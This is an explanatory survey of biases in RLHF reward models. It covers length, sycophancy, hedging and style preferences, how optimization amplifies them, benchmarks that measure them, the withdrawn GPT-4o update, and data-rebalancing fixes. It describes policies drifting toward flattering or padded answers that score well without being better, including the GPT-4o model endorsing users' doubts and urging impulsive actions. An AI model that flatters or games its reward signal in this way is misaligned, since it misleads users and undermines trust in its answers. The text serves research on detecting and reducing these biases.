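# Reducing length bias, sycophancy and other targeted biases in reward models

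## Reward models and what counts as a bias in one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone, is hard to write down as a rule, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on these preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its responses score higher.

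A reward model's score is only a prediction, and it can depend on things nobody meant to reward. Reward models often favour answers that are longer, more flattering or more confident, whatever their quality, and a policy trained on the scores can shift toward such answers. Researchers have proposed many methods for removing one such preference at a time while leaving the rest of the score intact.

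### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, of which an annotator has marked one as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected one). The annotator's choice is visible but the scores behind it are not, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

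P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Training looks for the network weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

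loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 2, and about 2.13 when the same gap is in the wrong direction. Training therefore adjusts the weights mostly in response to pairs the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the gap between two scores enters the loss, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss. A score of 2.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

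A reward model can also lower its loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not that feature makes a response better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) runs its experiments on human preference data in which the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of pairs. A scorer that only counted words would rank all of those pairs correctly.

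The network is usually an existing language model with an added linear layer called the reward head. The language model processes the prompt and response and produces, at the last token (the last word-piece of the text), a vector h that summarises them. The reward head multiplies h by a learned weight vector w to give the score, r = w · h. Because the head is linear, an unwanted preference can enter through w. If some direction in h tracks response length and w has a component along that direction, the score changes with length. Lambert notes that developers commonly train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

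### How the score steers a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. For each prompt, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Only the order of the scores matters, since any transformation that kept the order would pick the same response. This setting best fits Sun and Shen's (2024) argument, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, that the Bradley–Terry model is a convenience and that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly.

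Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process tends to run off into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

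average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the responses of the new policy π have drifted from those of π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, and it limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that additional network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.

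The objective has an exact solution, which is useful later:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

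Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss yields a loss on the policy alone:

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

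The policy still contains an implicit reward, which is how much more probable it makes a response than π₀ does. Any unwanted pattern in the preference pairs goes directly into this reward. A separate reward model can also be used indirectly. For example, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human labels on 8,000 pairs with their reward model's rankings, then ran DPO on the relabeled pairs.

### When an attribute belongs to quality

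A targeted bias is a named, unwanted dependence of a reward model's score on an attribute of the response, such as its length, its agreement with the user or the confidence it expresses. The difficulty in applying this definition is deciding which dependences are unwanted.

Some papers stipulate what counts as a bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the contents of a prompt and response into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors, in which it includes length and style. A robust reward model should then give the same score when only the non-causal factors change. In its theory, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly assumes that the true reward depends only on causal attributes, with a coefficient of zero on every term that involves a spurious attribute.

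Length does not fit this scheme well. One proof may be longer than another because it includes a step that the other leaves out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports an experiment in which instructions asked for brief answers, asked for thorough ones, or set no restriction. The thorough answers won most often and the brief ones least, and the paper attributes the difference to the amount of information in the answer. If so, part of the apparent preference for longer answers is a preference for more informative ones.

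Using human experts does not make it easier to separate length bias from a preference for quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal work that a language model had produced at several levels of quality. The better output in a pair was almost always longer. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers then regenerated the weaker output to be longer than the better one and showed the new pairs to the same attorneys. Preference for the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length has the same effect in both directions, about two thirds of the original preference above chance is associated with length. The researchers do not call all of this bias, because the longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed their quality in other ways. That caution seems right, and it applies to any reward model trained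 on similar judgments.

Lamparth and colleagues define the term more carefully, calling an attribute spurious if it provides no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other attributes under study are known. Length is usually not spurious by this definition because it contributes directly to the reward through completeness, though it also correlates with hedging and sycophancy. Preference data alone cannot show how much of length's effect comes from each.

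Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, has the same structure. Agreeing with a user who is right is correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) therefore measures agreement with the user's stance but counts it as sycophancy only on prompts where that stance is false.

A bias can be defined clearly as the effect of an attribute on the score when quality stays fixed. Length bias, in this sense, is the effect of a response's length, and it can favour long or short answers.

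### Two answers, one length term

Suppose a reward model's score equals the quality of the answer plus 0.005 for every token, and consider two answers to the same question.

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Length term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

A is the better answer, but B scores 0.6 higher. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives B a probability of σ(0.6), or about 0.65, of winning the comparison. Without the length term, B would score 0.4 lower than A, and its probability of winning would be about 0.40. At this rate, 80 additional tokens cancel A's lead in quality.

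The example assumes that the quality column already includes the value of the extra tokens, but in practice nobody has such a column. Suppose it missed some substance, and each token on this kind of question adds 0.002 in real value. Then both answers are worth 1.2 and should tie. If the true figure is above 0.002, B is the better answer, and a correction that removes the whole length term will pick the wrong one. This error is called overcorrection, which means removing so much of an attribute's influence that the bias reverses or useful information is lost. If the true figure is 0.002, a good correction would keep that amount per token and remove the other 0.003, which requires knowing the split.

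### Why optimization enlarges a small bias

Predicting 0.65 instead of 0.40 is a moderate error in forecasting what annotators will choose, but it has a large effect once a policy trains on the score. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, then by the exact solution above, the optimized policy gives B about 99.8% of the time. Without the length term, it would give B less than 2% of the time.

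Best-of-N behaves similarly. Suppose one response in ten resembles B and the rest resemble A. About 81% of the time, a set of 16 draws will include at least one B, and selecting by the biased score will then return a B. Selecting by quality alone would return a B only if all 16 draws were B.

Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. Optimization changes the average level of any attribute in proportion to the covariance between that attribute and exp(r/β) across the reference policy's responses. When the optimization pressure is weak (β large), the change is approximately the attribute's covariance with the score itself, divided by β. In that case, a yes-or-no attribute such as agreement becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it, and less common if they score lower. For best-of-N, the weight that replaces exp(r/β) is the response's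 score percentile raised to the power N − 1. As N grows, this weight shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring responses.

The shift is small, however, if the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the attribute, because there is little variation to select from. Under strong pressure, the averages can also be misleading, because rare responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the drift.

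Another concern is that a policy in training can move beyond the responses the annotators saw. In the example, a 1,000-token response gets 5.0 from the length term alone, over twelve times the quality difference between A and B, even if no annotator ever compared answers that long. Lambert treats such over-optimization as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. As they trained a policy against one of the models, its scores on both rose at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The KL penalty slows this process but does not distinguish the length term from the quality term, so raising β reduces the wanted improvement along with the unwanted drift.

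### Where one can intervene

Lamparth and colleagues use the term single-axis mitigation for any change that reduces the weight of one attribute in the score, measured by the best linear approximation of the score on a chosen set of responses. In the example, that means bringing 0.005 closer to zero. There are five places to do it:

- the data, for instance by adding pairs in which the shorter answer wins, so that counting tokens no longer lowers the loss;
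- the training objective, with an additional term or a modified architecture that discourages the score from following length;
- later fine-tuning, which takes a finished reward model and trains it further on corrective examples, either in full or through an adapter, a small set of added weights;
- the score, by estimating the length term and subtracting it after the model has produced its number;
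- the internal representation, by finding the direction in h that carries length and removing it before the reward head reads the vector.

These options have different requirements. Someone who only has access to a model's scores can still subtract a length term, but changing the data or the objective requires retraining the model. Editing h requires access to the network's internals. DPO allows fewer of these corrections than the other uses because it never computes a separate score during training, so any correction has to go into the preference pairs or the loss.

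## Where the biases come from and how they are measured

Chatbots usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of this increase to the reward model, whereas researchers had for some years attributed it mainly to a quirk of PPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack ranks pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

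To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. Improvement within a bin owes little to length. It made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, but with a heavier KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share was still only 15%. The Stack answers started near the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

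Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators (language models prompted to choose between two answers) preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did one percentage point better than the real one. But the length-trained policy must have learned something besides length, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding. The simulated annotators may also have a length bias.

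### How a slight skew becomes a strong preference

None of the three datasets favours long answers very strongly. The label prefers the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet when Singhal and colleagues used reward models trained on these datasets to score sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, even though its labels favour longer answers the least.

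Reward models seem to rely on length because it is easy to learn. The researchers recorded the gap between the chosen and the rejected score for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs with large positive gaps, while the shorter answer had won in the overwhelming majority of those with large negative gaps, where the model was confidently wrong. The other reasons why one answer is better than another vary from prompt to prompt and are often faint. Length can therefore dominate the score if the network learns no better feature, even though it predicts the preferred answer only 56% of the time. Balancing the data by length brought the correlation between length and score to around zero on WebGPT and Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD, so the skew in the labels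 cannot be the whole cause.

### Whether annotators reward agreement

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because it requires judging whether a response agrees with the user and whether it should, while measuring length only requires counting tokens. The evidence on whether annotators prefer agreement is correspondingly more mixed.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the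 user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Being more truthful also raised that chance.

A second experiment used 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment, so agreeing with the user meant endorsing a falsehood. For each prompt, the researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive text that agreed with the user, selected by best-of-N from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive text above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest group of misconceptions the persuasive text scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably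 as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so their errors seem to come more from failing to tell a good false argument from a true one than from a liking for flattery. A reward model trained on their labels would learn sycophancy in either case.

Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy. Choosing answers by best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of them, but two of the three increased during reinforcement learning. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

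*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale to measure whether preference data favors agreeable responses. A language model first labels the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The score is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it is less agreeable. It was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that both responses were equally agreeable.

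The breakdown by type of claim matters more than these averages. In hh-rlhf the gap is about 15 points where the user makes a valid factual claim and only 3.4 where the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. That is mild evidence against the idea that annotators like being agreed with whether or not the claim is valid. Chatbot Arena is less reassuring, with a gap of 23.4 points on the same kind of invalid claim and 14.2 on valid factual claims. In Community Alignment the gap on those invalid claims is −2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation protocol accounts for some of the difference, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions while hh-rlhf workers play the part of a user. They also raise the possibility that a network trained on a dataset full of valid claims, where agreement is rewarded for good reasons, may still learn the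 simpler rule that agreement scores well. This fits what Singhal and colleagues saw with length.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday the 27th by changing the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

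OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what probably made a ChatGPT update sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish the signals' weights or results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

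OpenAI's testing before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Thumbs ratings were among the measures in such tests, so the test was poorly suited to exposing a fault that came partly from optimizing for those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the good evaluation and A/B test results.

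### Correlations, pooled and within prompts

The easiest way to look for a bias is to score many responses and correlate the scores with the attribute. Pooling responses to different prompts can make this correlation badly misleading. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a factual question, 50 and 100 tokens long, at 1.0 and 0.8, and two essays responding to another prompt, 500 and 600 tokens long, at 3.0 and 2.8. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt, but the correlation between length and score across all four responses is 0.97.

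Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a difference in average score between two prompts may mean nothing, and best-of-N and GRPO ignore it. A correlation between length and score that pools responses from all prompts includes these differences. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt and then averaging the results excludes them, so this within-prompt correlation is closer to what a policy responds to. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed both correlations for five reward models, using 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. An existing method for correcting finished scores reduced the pooled figure to 0.04 but slightly increased the within-prompt figure, to 0.12.

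Neither number controls for quality. A good reward model will show a positive correlation if the policy's longer answers tend to be more complete, and a negative one if the policy rambles on prompts it can't answer well. An average near zero can also hide that length helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

### Counterfactual pairs and human labels

A counterfactual pair measures a bias more directly because its two responses differ in only one attribute. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five attributes: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

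Any rewrite by a language model changes more than it was asked to change. The wording becomes smoother, say, or a small mistake disappears. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. GPT-4o first turns the original response into a version y′ with more of the attribute, then rewrites y′ to take the attribute out again, which gives a version y. The comparison is between y′ and y, so both sides carry the marks of rewriting. Two measures follow, each an average over N pairs, where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

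skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x, y′) > r(x, y)]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[r(x, y′) > r(x, y)] − 1[most annotators prefer y′] |

Skew is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute. Its target is the rate at which human annotators prefer that version on the same pairs, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Both measures are necessary because a model can match the annotators' overall rate while differing from them on individual pairs.

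The researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and tested four open reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of cases, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so miscalibration was low. For sycophancy, the models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from the majority's in 40.6% of pairs.

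Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human labels. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. It is 85.7% for vagueness, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%, or a little less here because annotators could also declare a tie. For sycophancy and length, the majority vote on any one pair therefore carries little information, and miscalibration against it is hard to interpret. The human skew is more reliable because it averages over the whole set. The 26-point gap between models and people on length is too large to be explained by sampling error.

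The pairs also isolate a single feature less well than their name suggests. In the paper's example for length, the short text says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds which exercises, for how many minutes a day, and a drop in the stress hormone cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. Comparing the models with people who saw the same pairs partly makes up for this.

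Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases in the training data shared by all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the counterfactual pairs, the presence of an attribute correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward model choices.

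The paper interprets this as models amplifying small imbalances in their data, and the jargon result is consistent with that. But lists had a larger imbalance than jargon, and the models agreed with people quite well on lists, so the larger imbalance did not produce the larger error. All four models were also trained on the same dataset, so there is no comparison with a model trained without the imbalance. The researchers' attempt to remove the preferences by fine-tuning on corrective pairs is a more direct test, and belongs with the other fine-tuning methods.

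### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

Human labels are unnecessary if one response is plainly wrong. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false and lowered its score to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

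RM-Bench contains about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of them GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so that a reward model cannot pass by recognising the stronger author. Each response comes in a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Setting three right responses against three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, and the benchmark groups them by style:

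| Accuracy | Style of the right response, compared with the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Easy | more elaborate |
| Normal | the same |
| Hard | plainer |

A 2024 reward model whose overall accuracy of around 70% was among the best scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. Newer work such as *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses the same three accuracies.

The signed gap between easy and hard accuracy measures style bias better than hard accuracy alone. Hard accuracy falls when a reward model favours elaborate answers, but a model that penalizes them would gain on the hard comparisons and lose on the easy ones, so it would look robust on the hard score alone. The same-style comparisons are not perfectly matched in length. In the chat part, detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and detailed right ones 351, which slightly favours a model that prefers short text.

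*RM-Bench* covers only style and does not test language models that judge by writing out a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests eleven such judges and seven reward models. The two types should be tested separately because a low level of bias in one is weak evidence about the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half and reward models in somewhat fewer.

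### Bias levels in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested one reward model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones at or near the top of current leaderboards. Three of the newer ones come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The table gives the models' results on three biases. The hedging column is in percentage points and the others are in per cent.

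| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

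For the length test, a language model attempted a set of grade-school maths problems 100 times each. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at greater length without changing the answer, raising the average to 477 words. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one was original or lengthened.

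DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, and its 83.7% accuracy on the padded solutions is almost purely a preference for long text. In contrast, padding a correct solution lowered the newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, so they often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. That is plausible, but they had no versions of the same models trained without the curation for comparison.

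It is unclear how general the reversed bias is. Among 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths problem, the within-prompt correlation between length and score was almost zero for all four newer models, between −0.02 and 0.03. On open-ended prompts, it was slightly positive for three of them. The penalty may apply mainly to heavy padding, which nearly tripled the length of the solutions and added nothing to them, or to some other trait of the rewritten text. Saying that a reward model has or lacks length bias therefore means little without specifying how it was tested.

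To test hedging, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged, using questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A competent reward model, in their view, should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. The models often broke this order by ranking a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both versions were wrong, the four newer models preferred the hedged one in fewer than 6% of maths questions.

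A related test attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and checked which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would score high confidence highest on questions it can answer and low confidence highest on those it cannot. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's own success ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

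To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues first kept only the questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct option. They then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message ("I think the answer is ...") and counted how often the model now favoured the suggested answer. The filter was meant to rule out lack of knowledge as the reason for the change. All five models switched to the suggested answer in some cases, from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's figure deserves some doubt, since a model that is close to guessing will pass the filter by luck on many questions and may change its choice after any alteration to the prompt. That doubt does not apply to AllenAI-Llama-8B, which is a strong model by other measures and still favoured the wrong suggestion 58% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, it favoured the suggested answer in 99.6% of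 cases.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases that earlier work on reward models had largely overlooked. When the prompt listed the answer options in running text, DeBERTa favoured correct answers that came last, while the newer models favoured those that came first. All five reward models also scored text somewhat differently depending on which language model's style it resembled. The researchers measured resemblance by how much more probable the text was under a given language model than under nine others. Correlations between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B.

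## Removing the bias from the training data

Changing the training pairs is the most direct way to stop a reward model from relying on length, since the network and the loss can stay mostly unchanged. The methods differ in which pairs they add or remove, but length can still influence the score with each of them.

The question "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" can illustrate all of them. Suppose an annotator preferred "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap" to "About five minutes." The chosen answer is correct, but it is also ten words longer, and nothing in the pair indicates whether training should reward correctness or length.

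### Deleting pairs until the lengths balance

Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by how much the chosen and rejected responses differed in length, in steps of 10 tokens. In each group where the longer response won more often than it lost, they deleted pairs at random until wins and losses were equal. The egg pair would need a counterpart, such as a pair where "Ten to twelve minutes" beat a rambling answer that was ten words longer and never gave a time. On the balanced data, a scorer that only counts tokens is right half the time.

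The table compares reward models trained on the original data, the balanced data, or data with added pairs that mix responses from different prompts. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs ranked correctly. Correlation is the within-prompt correlation between response length and score.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
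|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 0.72 | 70.0 | 0.55 | 80.0 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6 | −0.13 | 61.9 | −0.09 | 73.1 | 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5 | 0.35 | 72.6 | 0.37 | 80.0 | 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but also most of the model's ability to predict preferences. Accuracy fell nine points to 52.6%, below the 55.7% one would get by always picking the longer answer. The original model had probably learned little that was independent of length. Balancing also shrinks the dataset by deleting pairs, but the reduction on WebGPT, at least 11% given the skew in its labels, seems too small to explain the drop.

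RLCD had the opposite problem, with accuracy falling by seven points while the correlation hardly changed. Balancing equalizes only token counts, so if longer answers also tend to contain more detail or more lists, a reward model can favor those features and still score long answers higher. That might be a bias or a reasonable preference, and it's impossible to tell which from the correlation alone.

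Results for the policies were also mixed. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 for the starting model. Simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons on Stack, but in 44% on RLCD. These results are from 2023 and used 7-billion-parameter models. Later re-tests are covered with the evidence on agreement with human preferences.

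### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Random pairing, the last row of the table, was the only data change Singhal and colleagues tried that did not lower accuracy. They paired a prompt's rejected response with a response chosen under a different prompt, and labeled the rejected one as the better of the two. For example, "About five minutes" would be labeled as better than a long, well-liked explanation of mortgage rates written for another prompt. They had not designed this change to target length, but it reduced the correlation with length by a third to a half.

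An experiment by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, suggests why it helps. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of rated conversations, and replaced each held-out prompt with the words "empty prompt" or another prompt chosen at random. The models still scored the same response higher in 85% to 92% of pairs. Some of this is legitimate, because a fluent, complete answer is often better than a sloppy one whatever the question. But a model that uses the prompt so little must be scoring mostly on properties of the response alone, and length is an easy property to learn.

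*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, made random pairing systematic. For each prompt, the method adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts. The original pair keeps its label. Either of the prompt's own responses beats any of the four added ones, and any two added responses tie, with a target probability of 0.5. For the egg question, the mortgage explanation therefore loses to "About five minutes" but ties with a two-line pancake recipe, even though it is much longer.

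Each original pair yields 14 new ones, most of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues sampled half of the new pairs and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs brought the total to 2.4 million. About 60% of chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones in the original data, but the chosen responses were shorter on average in the enlarged set.

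The method does not require anyone to specify the unwanted attribute. To test this, the researchers planted one by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some of a policy's answers and used each reward model to pick the best of N answers. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than the RRM did.

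The main results come from a model built on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together and predicts which one wins, whereas most reward models score each response separately. On RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. The largest gain, from 51.54% to 65.57%, was on Chat Hard, a category with many wrong answers that look attractive. Accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial attributes affect mathematics and code less, but this would better explain a lack of improvement than a decline.

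The loss may not be typical. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports RRM results for six combinations of language model and reward model type, including the one Liu and colleagues used, all trained on a different dataset from theirs. Reasoning accuracy rose in five of the six, and average accuracy rose in all of them, including the three that score each response separately. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes the pairing as effective.

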